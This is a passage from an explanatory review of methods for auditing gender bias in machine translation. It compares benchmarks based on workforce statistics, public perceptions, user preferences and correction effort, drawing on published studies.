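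Claude also labelled the translations. For each occupation it found, it quoted the words it had relied on, wrote a short description of the job and marked the gender as masculine, feminine or "not clear". Software discarded an occupation if the quoted words weren't in the text or the description didn't match an ISCO-08 entry. The team added these checks because in early trials Claude had listed a customer service representative for a sentence that only mentioned a call centre.

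To test the labelling, the team built another 29,415 French texts and 29,415 Greek texts with known genders. The labels were right 98.3% of the time in French and 99.5% in Greek. This is much better than the 87% agreement for WinoMT's software, but the two checks aren't equivalent. Stanovsky and colleagues checked WinoMT's software on real machine translations, some of them incoherent, while the purpose-built French and Greek texts were probably cleaner.

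Claude therefore wrote the sentences, labelled the answers and was one of the six systems in the audit. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues accept that a biased model could distort the labels, but argue that reading the gender of a job title is much simpler than translating it. That seems right for the labels, but it's less reassuring about the source texts, where a model could hint at a gender without stating it, for example through a hobby or an adjective. The experts may not have caught all of these hints, and the "pretty doctor" experiment suggests that even small ones matter.

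Fuller texts are still better for estimating shares. With many texts per occupation, one odd wording can't determine the result, and an occupation's feminine share can take intermediate values such as 30% or 70%. Templates are better for isolating a cause. An auditor without the resources for a set like GAMBIT-MT could write about ten templates and use each with every occupation, which would at least show how much the wording affects the results.

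### Neutral, missing and unclear outputs

Some translations don't fit in either the masculine or the feminine column. The translation may be neutral, as when a system writes "they are a doctor". The person may be missing because the system left them out or translated "engineer" as *ingeniería*, Spanish for "engineering". Or the translation may have a gender that the software can't detect.

Some genders go undetected because of spelling. French and Italian shorten the article to *l'* before a vowel for both genders, and the masculine and feminine Hebrew words for "baker" look identical without vowel marks. The number of unclear cases therefore varies between languages. For the larger M2M-100 model, Renduchintala and Williams couldn't determine the gender in 22% of Italian translations, compared with 1% of German ones. They attribute most inconclusive results to translation errors, and point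 out that if these errors are more common for one gender, that is itself a sign of imbalance.

A single audit can treat unclear outputs in two ways. On WinoMT, Manna and colleagues couldn't detect a gender in 12.8% of TowerInstruct's translations and 9.4% of Llama 2's. They counted these as errors when calculating accuracy but left such cases out of "Prior Bias". Both choices are defensible, but if all of TowerInstruct's unclear translations were correct, its accuracy would be 71.4% instead of 58.6%.

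The problem is larger with natural sentences. When TowerInstruct translated Rescigno and colleagues' sentences into Italian, it made 215 people of ambiguous gender masculine and 35 feminine. But 488 people labelled in the English had no labelled counterpart in the Italian, largely because Italian usually leaves out subject pronouns. Some of those translations preserved the ambiguity. Rescigno and colleagues chose not to label neutral Italian wording, so their totals don't separate successful neutral translations from those that left the person out. Only one linguist did the labelling, so they have no measure of how often two people would agree.

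An auditor can avoid most of this by reporting four counts: masculine, feminine, neutral and undetermined. Suppose a system translates 100 sentences and produces 60 masculine forms, 20 feminine, 10 neutral and 10 undetermined. Masculine forms make up 75% of those classified as masculine or feminine. That share would be 78% if all ten undetermined cases were masculine and 67% if they were all feminine. Someone has to read the undetermined cases only if the verdict changes within that range. The neutral cases should stay separate throughout, because how to treat them depends on the benchmark.

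### Whether a masculine form means a man

Even a correctly labelled masculine form can be hard to interpret, because French and Spanish conventionally use the masculine when gender is unknown. If a system follows that convention, counting each masculine form as a man overstates its bias.

Readers, though, have trouble including women in a masculine plural. *Gauging the Impact of Gender Grammaticization in Different Languages* describes a French experiment in which people saw a family word such as *tante* ("aunt"), followed by a masculine plural such as *infirmiers* ("nurses"), and decided whether the first person could belong to the group. In French, an aunt can be one of the *infirmiers*, but people said yes more often and more quickly when the family word referred to a man. They did this even though nursing is a stereotypically female job, so the grammatical form seems to have had an effect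 separate from the stereotype.

Other methods give similar results. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* reports that researchers have consistently found a male bias for masculine job and role nouns in German, French and Norwegian, using reading times, eye-tracking and recordings of brain activity as well as sentence judgements. *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men* reviews research on masculine generics more broadly and finds that they usually bring men to mind more than women, but it also cites two studies with null results.

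Many of these experiments used plural nouns for groups, whereas test sentences for translation are often about one person, so the results may not carry over exactly. Readers might be even less likely to interpret a singular *el médico* as generic, because it can't refer to a mixed group, but experiments on plurals can't establish that.

Rescigno and colleagues never treat the masculine as neutral. This is reasonable for an audit of what readers will understand. The feminine forms are more informative for an audit of what a system has learned about each job. *Infirmières* can only refer to women, so a system that uses it for nurses but makes doctors masculine is basing gender on the occupation, whether its masculine forms are male or neutral.

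The vocabulary of the target language can also limit what an auditor can conclude, as with the French *médecin*. Stanovsky and colleagues note that the French *soldat* ("soldier") and the Spanish *sastre* ("tailor") have no feminine form. Russian has a feminine word for "doctor", *врачиха*, but Staliūnaitė and colleagues explain that people consider it rude and use the masculine *врач* even for a doctor they know is a woman, sometimes with a feminine verb. Software that looks only at the noun would mark a good translation as an error. It's safest to list such words before the audit and report them separately. An auditor should also write "60% masculine forms" instead of "60% men", because the software counted forms.

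### Automatic quality scores

Auditors might remove bad translations before counting by using an automatic quality score, which software gives to a translation, often without a human translation to compare it with. A gender bias in these scores could affect the count. It could also affect which systems developers choose, because they use the scores to compare systems.

In *GAMBIT+*, Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) tested ten scores for WMT 2025, an annual machine translation conference. They took the English GAMBIT texts and added Turkish and Finnish versions. They then used Claude to produce a masculine and a feminine translation of each text in eleven languages, including French and Spanish. The two translations were supposed to differ only in the gender of the occupation and the words that agree with it. Since the source texts left the gender ambiguous, a fair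 score would rate both translations the same.

None of the ten did. The differences were statistically significant for every score in every language, but with 8,771 texts per language pair, even a small difference would be. The size of the differences is harder to judge. Filandrianos and colleagues express the average gap as a percentage of each score's range, and the results run from 3% to 104%. An average gap can't be larger than the range of the individual scores, so they must have calculated the range from something else, perhaps averages. The percentages are therefore more useful for rough comparison than as literal sizes.

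The direction of the preferences is clearer. Averaged over the scores, preference for the masculine version was strongest for jobs such as ships' engineer and plumber, and preference for the feminine version was strongest for jobs such as midwife and child care worker. Preferences for the masculine reached 18%, compared with 7% for the feminine. Texts with more gendered words also tended to have larger gaps.

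The translations themselves may account for some of this. A second, more capable Claude model checked a tenth of the pairs and found that 97% of the French ones differed only in gender, compared with 87% of the Icelandic ones. In the Icelandic example that the team prints, the two versions call the professor "Mr" and "Mrs". The English has no such title, so a metric could reasonably give these versions a lower score. For translations from English, the average gap was 26% for Icelandic, 12% for Spanish and 9% for French. French still had a gap even though nearly all of its checked pairs differed only in gender.

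An auditor who discards low-scoring translations could therefore be discarding those with feminine plumbers and masculine midwives, which would make the system's output look more stereotyped than it is. Counting every translation avoids this. If some must be discarded, a person should choose them, preferably without seeing the gender of the job title.

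## Occupational statistics as the benchmark

Auditors who choose occupational statistics as the benchmark have used the official figures either as an upper limit on inequality or as a target.

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, use occupational statistics as an upper limit, assuming that a translation tool should reflect "at most the inequality existent in society". A system that used "she" for half of all architects and engineers would pass, because it would be less unequal than the US workforce, where women hold about 16% of those jobs. They don't present this limit as an ideal. They say that keeping translations into English gender-neutral would be a valid aim, but they expect any tool that learns from society's texts to retain some of society's bias.

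Farkas and Németh define bias as amplification of existing segregation, but they measure it against an "optimal translator" that follows the real distribution in each occupation. In practice, a system therefore counts as biased if it departs from that distribution in either direction. For example, 73% of statisticians in Hungary are women, and Google Translate used "he" for a statistician. Farkas and Németh count this as bias, although it doesn't amplify existing segregation.

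The test Prates and colleagues apply is also narrower than their principle, because it calls a system negatively biased only if its masculine forms exceed men's share of the job. A system that made every nurse feminine would exaggerate society's inequality and still pass. An auditor should therefore specify whether the occupational statistics are an upper limit on masculine forms or a target, and whether an excess of feminine forms counts as bias.

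### Google Translate in 2018

Prates and colleagues took their job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They split up rows that contained several jobs and removed vague entries such as "Computer occupations, all other" and gendered ones such as "waiter/waitress", which left 1,019 titles. They put each title into a sentence like "he/she is an engineer" in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Turkish, Japanese and Swahili, and translated the sentences into English with Google Translate. The paper gives the test date as April 2018 in one place and August 2018 in another, both before Google began offering feminine and masculine versions side by side.

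Of the translations, 11.76% had a feminine pronoun, 58.93% a masculine one and 15.94% a neutral one. The software couldn't find a pronoun in the remaining 13%. Women's average share of the same jobs was 35.94%, so Prates and colleagues concluded that Google Translate under-represented women even compared with an unequal workforce.

The 11.76%, however, is a share of all translations, including the neutral and unreadable ones, while the labour figures cover only women and men. Among the 70.69% of translations with a gendered pronoun, 16.6% were feminine (11.76 ÷ 70.69). This reduces the gap from 24 percentage points to 19.

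The feminine share of gendered pronouns also varied widely by language, from 38% for Finnish and 37% for Hungarian to 4% for Turkish and 0% for Japanese. The Finnish and Hungarian figures were slightly higher than women's average share of the jobs. Some of the feminine pronouns for Hungarian may have been correct translations of a gendered source, since the paper's example for "nurse" is *ápolónő*, which ends in the Hungarian word for "woman".

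Grouping the jobs shows where the system departed from the workforce. These are eight of the 22 categories, without the neutral and unreadable translations:

| Category | Women among US workers | Feminine share of gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 87% | 36% |
| Education, training and library | 73% | 31% |
| Office and administrative support | 72% | 16% |
| Business and financial operations | 54% | 9% |
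| Life, physical and social science | 47% | 7% |
| Architecture and engineering | 16% | 3% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 4% | 8% |
| Construction and extraction | 3% | 12% |

Across all 22 job categories in the figures from Prates and colleagues, women's share of jobs and the frequency of feminine pronouns have a correlation of about 0.75, although the paper reports finding none. The correlation would probably be lower for individual job titles, because averaging removes much of the variation between them. Still, the system's pronouns seem to have followed women's share of jobs to some extent, with far too few feminine pronouns in most categories and slightly too many in the two most male-dominated ones.

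The 35.94% is an average over job titles, so it counts a rare job as much as a common one. In 2019, women held 47.0% of all US jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. The average over titles is lower mainly because the official list splits some male-dominated industries into many titles. Production, maintenance and construction supply 423 of the 1,019 titles. Using fewer titles for factory work would have raised the benchmark without any change in who does the work. Comparing each occupation with its own figure avoids this problem.

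### Turkish job titles in 2021

Ciora, Iren and Alikhani (2021), in *Examining Covert Gender Bias*, ran a similar test from Turkish into English in April 2021. They ran 1,617 job titles that exist in both Turkey and the United States through four commercial systems. Feminine pronouns appeared in 1.11% of the translations from Google, 1.18% from Amazon, 3.83% from Microsoft and 5.07% from Systran. Women were 31.78% of the workforce in Turkey and 47% in the United States.

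This comparison is between an average over job titles and a share of workers, so even a system that matched every occupation could miss both national figures. But this difference is unlikely to explain a result of 1%. Only 17 titles were given a feminine pronoun by at least three of the four systems. Six were types of nurse, and the others included beautician, fashion designer and bridal gown fitter. In groups of occupations where women were a minority, the systems almost never used "she".

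Ciora and colleagues also added adjectives to the job titles. Among sentences that originally had "she", 13% changed to "he" when the person was "very good" at the job and 38% when the person was "very bad" at it. The pattern is clear, but occupational statistics can't be used to judge it, because governments don't count workers by how good they are at their jobs.

Newer results also lean masculine. In *Translate With Care* (2025), Google Translate used "he" 75% of the time and "she" 19%. Its sentences differed from those in the earlier studies, so the figures don't establish a trend. Murillo and colleagues did compare 15 recent systems with labour figures, and none had a correlation above 0.49 with the Basque workforce.

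### Choosing a country

Prates and colleagues compared translations from all 12 languages with US workforce statistics. Farkas and Németh argue that statistics from the source language's country are also a reasonable choice, because a system may have learned its associations from text in either language. Google Translate was first trained on United Nations and European Parliament documents, which they think were probably mostly in English, and it has also learned from its users since 2014. Farkas and Németh therefore use both Hungarian and US figures.

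Their argument is about where a bias came from, not which workers the translations should resemble. If the aim is to describe people accurately, the relevant workers are the ones the text is about. A Hungarian email about a doctor is probably about a doctor in Hungary, even if an American reads it in English. This favours using the source country's statistics for everyday messages and local news. The target country's statistics may be better if the concern is what readers will come to believe about jobs where they live.

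The choice of country or region affects some figures more than others. Women's share of the whole workforce differs by about 15 percentage points between Turkey and the United States. But women make up 89% of receptionists in Murillo and colleagues' Basque figures and 90% in the US figures that Zhao and colleagues use in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (2018).

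Many languages are spoken in several countries. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues translated from English, which has no obvious source country, so they used figures for France and Greece, to match the target languages. They acknowledge that people also speak French and Greek elsewhere. Choosing a country for Spanish would be harder, since Mexico has more Spanish speakers than Spain.

Murillo and colleagues used figures for the Basque Country to judge both Spanish and French translations. Using the source region's figures for both languages means that any difference between the Spanish and French results must come from the translations. When no country is an obvious choice, an auditor could use figures from several and list the occupations for which the verdict changes.

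### Choosing a year and a population

Farkas and Németh compared translations from April 2020 with occupational statistics from 2011. Using the same year for Hungary and the United States made the two countries comparable, but the gender balance of some occupations may have changed in nine years. Recent figures are best for checking whether translations fit today's workers. Older figures may be fairer for measuring amplification, because much of a system's training text is older than the system.

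Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, whose labour data run from 2011 to 2023, point out that the gap between a system's outdated associations and the real workforce will widen as women enter more occupations. The system's measured bias can therefore increase even if its translations stay the same. A repeat audit should compare the new translations with both the old labour figures and the latest ones, to separate changes in the system from changes in the workforce.

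The latest annual averages for the United States, those for 2025, cover only 11 months because a government shutdown prevented the collection of data for October. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that they aren't strictly comparable with the averages for other years.

The auditor also has to know which people the figures cover. Murillo and colleagues took theirs from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service, in July 2025. Their paper doesn't specify whether the figures cover people in work or people registered as looking for it, and the share of women can be quite different in the two groups. Suppose an occupation has 700 men and 300 women, and 5% of the men and 10% of the women are looking for a new job. Women are 30% of the occupation but 46% of its job seekers (30 out of 65). Figures for people in work are the more natural choice for a sentence like "he/she is a doctor".

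### Matching job titles to the figures

The US figures don't give women's share of occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers. Prates and colleagues filled these gaps with the share for the wider category, so every rare production job got a benchmark of about 29% women, regardless of its actual share. Farkas and Németh left the missing occupations out, which reduced the US comparison to 239 categories, while the Hungarian census covered 485. The US figures also don't cover military jobs.

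Leaving out occupations that have no figures changes the mix of jobs, even if it seems safer than inventing the figures. For Hungary, Farkas and Németh had 15 categories in agriculture and 23 in crafts and light industry. For the United States, they had four and six. A system may do better against one country's figures partly because the two comparisons cover different jobs. An auditor can check this by repeating both comparisons with only the occupations that have figures for both countries.

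Even when figures exist, they may be too coarse. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues wrote texts for detailed ISCO-08 groups but had labour figures only for the broader groups one level up, so nurses and midwives, for example, share a single figure. If two equally large jobs are 20% and 80% women, the published figure for both together is 50%, and a system that matched each job exactly would appear to be 30 percentage points off for both. Farkas and Németh had a similar problem with "Dancers and Choreographers", a single category that is 58% women. Google Translate used "she" for the dancer and "he" for the choreographer, and only the choreographer's translation counted as biased, although "he" matched the majority if most choreographers in Hungary are men.

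Comparing two countries also requires matching their occupational classifications. Farkas and Németh linked Hungary's system, FEOR, to the American one, SOC, through ISCO. When the official match described a job badly, they chose a better one by hand. Some mismatches remained because the systems divide work differently. For example, the United States separates barbers from hairdressers, while Hungary puts them in one category.

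Ciora and colleagues accepted matches in which one country's title was broader than the other's or, for teaching jobs, referred to a different level of education. Some new jobs may have no good match. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues mention content creators and prompt engineers as jobs that ISCO-08 may not represent properly.

Matching job titles to official statistics can be difficult within a single country too. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), a study of AI models that process images and text, needed US figures for 40 everyday job titles. Accountants and auditors shared one row in the official table. "Laborer" had no clear equivalent, so the researchers combined all the occupations that require significant manual labour.

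Matching a job title to a different statistical category can change the benchmark. For "manager", Zhao and colleagues give women's share as 43%, using US figures for 2017, while Prates and colleagues give 39.8% for management occupations, from the same survey and year. The difference is small compared with the masculine default in most systems. But Farkas and Németh's optimal translator always uses the majority gender, so a few percentage points can reverse its choice for any job that is close to half women. An auditor should publish the full list of matches and check whether the doubtful ones affect the result.

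### What the system adds to society's inequality

The main argument for using occupational statistics is that they help separate the bias a system adds from the imbalance already in the workforce. If a system writes "he" for most engineers, its developer can reply that most engineers are men. Prates and colleagues say that if the pronouns only mirrored the workforce, the case for revising the software would be much weaker and some of the blame would shift away from it. Comparing the output with labour figures tests this defence. It clearly fails for office and administrative support, where 72% of the workers but only 16% of the gendered pronouns were female. Parity can't provide this test, because a departure from 50:50 could come from either the system or the workforce.

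The separation isn't complete, however, because systems learn from text, which can misrepresent the workforce. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) studied software that works out which person a pronoun refers to. In the US figures they used, 38.5% of managers were women, but in a large collection of web news, only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" were female. The three systems they tested never treated a manager as female.

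The first drop, from 38.5% to 5.18%, was already present in the text, and the systems caused only the second. Rudinger and colleagues attribute the second drop to the systems having to give a definite answer, which can turn a difference in percentages into an all-or-nothing result. A translation system that has to choose one pronoun faces the same problem. An auditor who compares its output only with workforce statistics will attribute both drops to the system. To isolate the system's contribution, the auditor would also need the gender shares in its training text, which developers of commercial systems rarely publish.

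The combined effect may be what matters to a user, since a mistaken impression of managers is just as wrong whether it came from the news or the software. The developer also chose the training text and could correct for its gaps. The workforce comparison is therefore better for measuring how far the whole process departs from reality than for finding the cause.

Prates and colleagues' other argument, that a tool trained on society's examples will inevitably retain some of the bias in them, is weaker because they also argue that developers can remove bias after training with fairly little effort. If that is right, the inequality in the training text doesn't determine how much inequality a system has to reproduce.

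### Objections and replies

One objection is that a workforce share is weak evidence about the person in a particular sentence. The doctor in "ő egy orvos" might be a surgeon, a children's doctor or a character in a novel set in 1950, and the share of women is probably different for each. Guessing about an individual from group statistics can also be morally wrong, even when the statistics are accurate. Deery and Bailey quote the philosopher Rima Basu on assuming that someone is a member of staff because of their skin colour. In some places a history of discrimination has made skin colour a good indicator of who is on the staff, but Basu still considers the assumption wrong.

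Defenders can reply that the benchmark applies to the pattern over many translations, not to guesses about individuals. This is a good defense of the auditor's use of the benchmark, but it doesn't help the developer much, because the system still has to choose a pronoun each time, and those choices produce the pattern. A deterministic system always translates the same sentence the same way, so it can't match a 40% share for that sentence.

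Another objection is that texts don't mention workers in proportion to their numbers. Rudinger and colleagues found that the female share of an occupation's mentions in news text correlated with the female share of its workforce (0.67) but was lower for most jobs. Only 9.2% of mentions of "doctor" were female, while Zhao and colleagues give women's share of US physicians as 38%. If a system translated a large sample of such news and made 38% of the doctors feminine, it would match the workforce but would probably misgender many of the men in the articles.

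The usual reply is that news coverage is unbalanced, so a system shouldn't copy it. That may be right, but using the workforce share as the benchmark then rests on a judgement about how visible women should be, rather than a prediction about the people in the text. Anyone who makes that judgement needs to explain why women's visibility should stop at their current share of the job instead of rising to half.

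Critics also object that the figures record the results of past exclusion. Women are 3% of workers in US construction and extraction, so a system that writes "he" for every builder matches the benchmark almost exactly, regardless of why the share is so low. The ceiling version partly avoids this problem because it allows a system to be more equal than society. Supporters of either version can also reply that a translation audit is meant to find what the system adds, and that hiring and training are problems for other institutions.

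This second reply assumes that a system which only reflects society adds nothing. Deery and Bailey give two reasons to doubt it. A system's output can reach many more people than the texts it learned from, and repetition is known to make people more likely to believe a claim. Those people may then write more text with the same bias, which developers use to train later systems. A translation service could match the labour figures exactly and still spread a stereotype in this way. An audit that compares shares wouldn't detect the effect, because it measures the content of the translations, not how many people read them.

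Official figures rarely have a category beyond women and men, so an auditor can compare only the gendered translations with them and has to report the neutral share separately. Prates and colleagues' Basque results show why both numbers are necessary. Of the translations, 59% had a neutral pronoun and fewer than 6% had a gendered one. Only 7% of those gendered pronouns were feminine, which looks like a severe masculine default if reported without the neutral share.

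## Public perceptions and user expectations as the benchmark

An auditor can also compare a system's output with what people expect. But "expectation" can mean people's beliefs about who does a job, the assumptions readers make about the person in a sentence, or users' preferences about what the system should do. These can differ even within one person. Suppose someone believes that 40% of surgeons are women, pictures a man on reading "the surgeon was late", and wants translations to leave the surgeon's gender open. With beliefs as the benchmark, the system should use feminine forms for 40% of surgeons. With assumptions, it should use them for almost none, and with preferences, it should use no gendered forms at all. A system that always writes "he" for surgeons does well only if the benchmark is readers' assumptions.

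### The Hungarian survey

Most of the available data are perception ratings. Farkas and Németh used a survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults that covered 100 occupations. About 200 people rated each occupation, so each respondent rated 20 on average. The six-point scale had no midpoint, so anyone who saw a job as neither masculine nor feminine still had to choose one side.

Farkas and Németh gave each answer a weight and averaged the weights to get a masculinity score, which was a very one-sided 98% for carpenters. If the weights were evenly spaced from 0% for the most feminine answer to 100% for the most masculine, a job would score 98% when nine raters in ten chose the most masculine answer and the tenth chose the next one down (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98). The answers in the preprint's carpenter table add up to 196 instead of 200, but even if four people were missing and all of them had chosen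 the most feminine answer, the score would still be about 96%.

The score is an average rating, so it doesn't mean that Hungarians think 2% of carpenters are women. The survey asked people how they had decided, and only 20% said they had judged by the actual share of women and men in the job. The preprint prints the same label for the next two answers, which 30% and 47% of respondents gave, so it's unclear how they differ. Personality traits were one of the options. Either way, at least three-quarters of respondents said they had judged by something other than the share of women and men. Someone might call carpentry masculine because it seems to need strength, and have no opinion about how many carpenters are women.

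This makes the Hungarian ratings a doubtful measure of beliefs about the workforce. They probably also reflect ideas about who is suited to a job, which is closer to what people usually mean by a stereotype.

### How closely ratings follow the workforce

Other surveys have asked about the workforce directly. One asked respondents to estimate the real proportion of women and men for 422 English names of occupations and social roles, on an 11-point scale from 0% to 100%. Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, compared the answers with real figures, mostly from official UK sources. They found figures for 290 of the roles and considered about 205 of them reliable. For these roles, the estimates correlated strongly with the real shares, at 0.85.

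A high correlation only means that people put the roles in roughly the right order. Gygax, Garnham and Doehren (2016), in *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, also fitted a line to the data:

estimated share of women = 0.242 + 0.479 × real share of women

For a role that is half women, the line predicts an estimate of 48% women, which is nearly right. It predicts 24% women for a role with no women and 72% for a role with no men. (The paper's text gives 89% men as the estimate for an all-male role, but the equation gives 76%.) So people knew which jobs were lopsided but underestimated the imbalance.

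The method may explain part of this. Respondents may have avoided the ends of the scale, either to seem open-minded or because they knew of exceptions. The official figures also record very small groups as zero, so shoemakers appear as all male even though up to 43% could be women. Excluding the roles recorded as 0% or 100% raises the slope from 0.479 to 0.564, but the estimates are still much less extreme than reality.

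Public beliefs can therefore be a milder benchmark for an auditor than occupational statistics. Women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the US, but the British line would predict an estimate of about 28%, between the workforce share and parity. A system that used feminine forms for 28% of aerospace engineers would match what people believe while exceeding the workforce share by 20 percentage points. Not every survey finds ratings between the workforce share and parity, as the Hungarian results for carpenters show, and this probably depends a lot on the question asked.

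Estimates and real shares differed by more than 50 percentage points for seven roles: tailor, barber, probation officer, hunter, archivist, curator and butler. In every case people overestimated the share of men. But Garnham and colleagues considered the real figures questionable for all of these except barber. Even the gap for barbers could be misleading if the official figures combine them with hairdressers, as Hungary's do.

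Gygax and colleagues warn that the same beliefs could shape both the workforce and people's ratings of who does each job, so accurate ratings may not come from observation alone. If people believe that women are worse at mathematics, they may rate mathematicians as mostly men, and girls who hear this belief may avoid careers in mathematics. The ratings would then be fairly accurate, but partly because of the prejudice. An auditor who finds that perception ratings and occupational statistics agree therefore can't treat one as independent support for the other.

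Asking for proportions doesn't keep stereotypes out of the results either. In *Stimulus Selection Based on Gender Ratios*, Kim, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) had people name and rate attributes of roles that researchers had selected by gender ratio. They conclude that such ratios indicate both stereotypes and a role's conceptual gender, and that the two overlap.

### Ratings from another time or place

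Researchers have collected perception ratings since at least 1975, when the psychologist Eva Shinar published a study in which college students rated occupations from masculine to feminine. Auditors can't use such old ratings to learn what people think of a job now, and the ratings don't cover newer jobs such as influencer.

The 1975 ratings could still help to date a system's stereotypes. If a system's choices fit them better than current ratings, it may have picked up associations from older text that its users no longer share. Only jobs whose ratings have changed would be informative, though. If people saw plumbing as masculine in 1975 and still do, a masculine translation of "plumber" fits both sets of ratings. The auditor would also need a recent survey with the same question and similar respondents, since a different question could produce a difference that looks like social change.

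In 2024, Burnel, Esnard and colleagues asked 116 people in France and 110 in Brazil to rate 56 occupations on a scale from 0 (masculine) to 100 (feminine) (*Data From the NeFeLaE Project*, 2026). They collected new ratings partly because the French ones from an earlier seven-language survey were over a decade old and came from Switzerland. The ratings from the two countries mostly matched, with 34 occupations masculine in both and 13 feminine in both. But cooks scored 35 in France and 64 in Brazil, and pastry chefs 41 and 72. An auditor who used the French ratings for translations into Brazilian Portuguese would have the wrong benchmark for both jobs.

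Some of the difference may be due to age, since the French respondents were 39 on average and the Brazilians 26. Burnel and colleagues also presented every job title in its masculine form, which they note can make a job seem more male-dominated. They asked how each job "is perceived", not how respondents saw it themselves. Doctors scored 45 in France, which means slightly masculine on a scale where 50 is "neutral". The score isn't an estimate that 45% of doctors are women, so an auditor can't simply use it as a target share of feminine forms.

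### What readers assume

People can know that some surgeons are women and still picture a man. Gygax and colleagues describe experiments in which people read that some surgeons were walking through a station, and then that several of "the women" weren't wearing coats. Readers had difficulty with the second sentence because they had already imagined men. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car accident and his injured son is taken to hospital, where a surgeon exclaims, "that is my son!" Many people can't work out that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

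Readers seem to assume that a surgeon is a man whether the proportion of male surgeons is fairly high or very high, much like translation software that always outputs the more probable pronoun. If they used their beliefs about proportions sensibly, they would treat a woman surgeon as less likely but possible. A benchmark based on readers' assumptions will therefore tend to be more extreme than one based on their beliefs about proportions, even if the same people supply both.

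Smacchia, Za and Arenas (2023), in *Does AI Reflect Human Behaviour?*, came close to measuring such assumptions directly. They wrote 30 Italian sentences about ten jobs, five done mostly by women and five mostly by men. The sentences had no subject pronouns and didn't reveal anyone's gender. The researchers asked 42 Italian speakers to fill in the missing pronouns in English versions, and also translated the sentences with five tools of the time, including Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-3.5.

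| Jobs | Answers from | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly done by women | People | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| Mostly done by women | Tools | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Mostly done by men | People | 14% | 79% | 7% |
| Mostly done by men | Tools | 6% | 94% | 0.4% |

The totals are similar, but the results for individual jobs differ. People used feminine forms for 24% of engineers and 65% of cleaners, while the tools used them for 4% and 47%. Against this benchmark, the 2023 tools used too many masculine forms for both jobs. One advantage of the method is that it produces a neutral share, which official statistics can't.

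The sample is too small to set a benchmark for ten jobs, let alone hundreds, and many respondents realised what the study was about. For jobs done mostly by women, 44% of the answers were feminine among the 16 respondents who didn't realise, compared with 62% among the 19 who did. Smacchia and colleagues don't consider this a substantial difference. But if the difference is real, people who aren't thinking about gender may have a masculine default, since those 16 used masculine forms slightly more often than feminine ones even for these jobs. Filling in a gap also forces respondents to choose a gender, which someone reading quickly might never do.

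### What users want when gender is unknown

Asking users what they want gives different results again. *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?*, a 2023 study of English-to-Italian translation, included a survey in which 98 people saw English sentences from European Union documents, each with a gendered and a neutral Italian translation. They preferred the neutral one in 42.5% of their answers and the gendered one in 21%, and considered the two equally good in the remaining 36.5%.

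Always using the neutral version would give people a translation they liked at least as much as the alternative in 79% of cases, compared with 57.5% for always using the gendered version. For these sentences, the preferences therefore favour neutral wording throughout. They aren't a reference distribution in which 42.5% of translations should be neutral.

Respondents accepted slightly longer sentences for neutrality, but they were less keen on short neutral wordings that lost some meaning or changed the tone. They preferred neutral language mainly in formal situations, so the result may not apply to a message to a friend. The respondents were also not typical of people who use translation software. They were volunteers with good English, most had a master's degree, and the survey may have attracted people who already cared about inclusive language. The survey did not offer them a masculine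 and a feminine version together.

German speakers at a workshop were more divided. In *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (2023), 20 people voted ten to ten between gender-neutral language and gender-inclusive language, which makes more than one gender visible. When three groups then had to choose a specific strategy, each chose a different one. One argument for neutral wording was that it avoids revealing someone's gender identity. The group that chose a system with an additional grammatical gender preferred including people to omitting gender, and thought the system would make direct translation easier.

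*What about em?* (2023) asked 149 people, many of them non-binary or transgender, how a translation should treat their own pronouns. The options were to avoid pronouns, copy the original pronoun, translate it into an equivalent, or list several. Respondents could choose more than one, and no single policy suited everyone. Unlike a user translating "ő egy orvos", these users know the right pronoun, and the difficulty is expressing it.

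These surveys are all small and date from 2022 or 2023, and none covers French or Spanish separately. Still, they show that an auditor can't assume all users have the same preference. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) argues that users should be able to choose among all the correct versions. The auditor would then check whether the version a user needs is available, and the share of feminine forms in the default output would matter less.

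### The work of correcting a translation

Preferences are partly about convenience, because users have to fix translations that use the wrong gender. In *What the Harm?* (2024), Savoldi and colleagues measured how much work this takes by having 88 people (the abstract rounds this to 90) correct Google Translate's translations of English sentences into Italian, Spanish or German. Most of the participants were professional translators, and 14 were Italian high-school students.

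Each sample had 250 sentences. One person corrected a translation so that it referred to a woman, and a different person corrected the same translation so that it referred to a man. Everyone did some of each, in varying order, so a slow or fussy editor couldn't create a difference between the genders. The instructions were to make only essential changes. These are the total times and the number of sentences changed for the samples from Wikipedia biographies:

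| Sample | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Changed, feminine | Changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated in English | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, ambiguous | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, ambiguous | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| German, ambiguous | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, ambiguous, students | 2 h 08 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |

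With a further Italian sample from TED talks, the feminine versions took about twice as long on average. They also needed about three times as much editing, based on the averages in the paper's table, although its text gives the figure as four times. The gap was wider for students than for professionals, mostly because the students changed little apart from the gendered words. Even when the English stated the person's gender, the feminine versions took 36% longer.

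Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what a user would pay a translator to make the corrections, and the feminine versions were more expensive. At a hypothetical €30 an hour, correcting the ambiguous Italian sample would cost €79 for the feminine version and €28.50 for the masculine. If the translator charged by the word instead, the user would pay the same for both and the translator would do the extra work unpaid. Existing automatic measures of bias didn't reflect these differences in effort.

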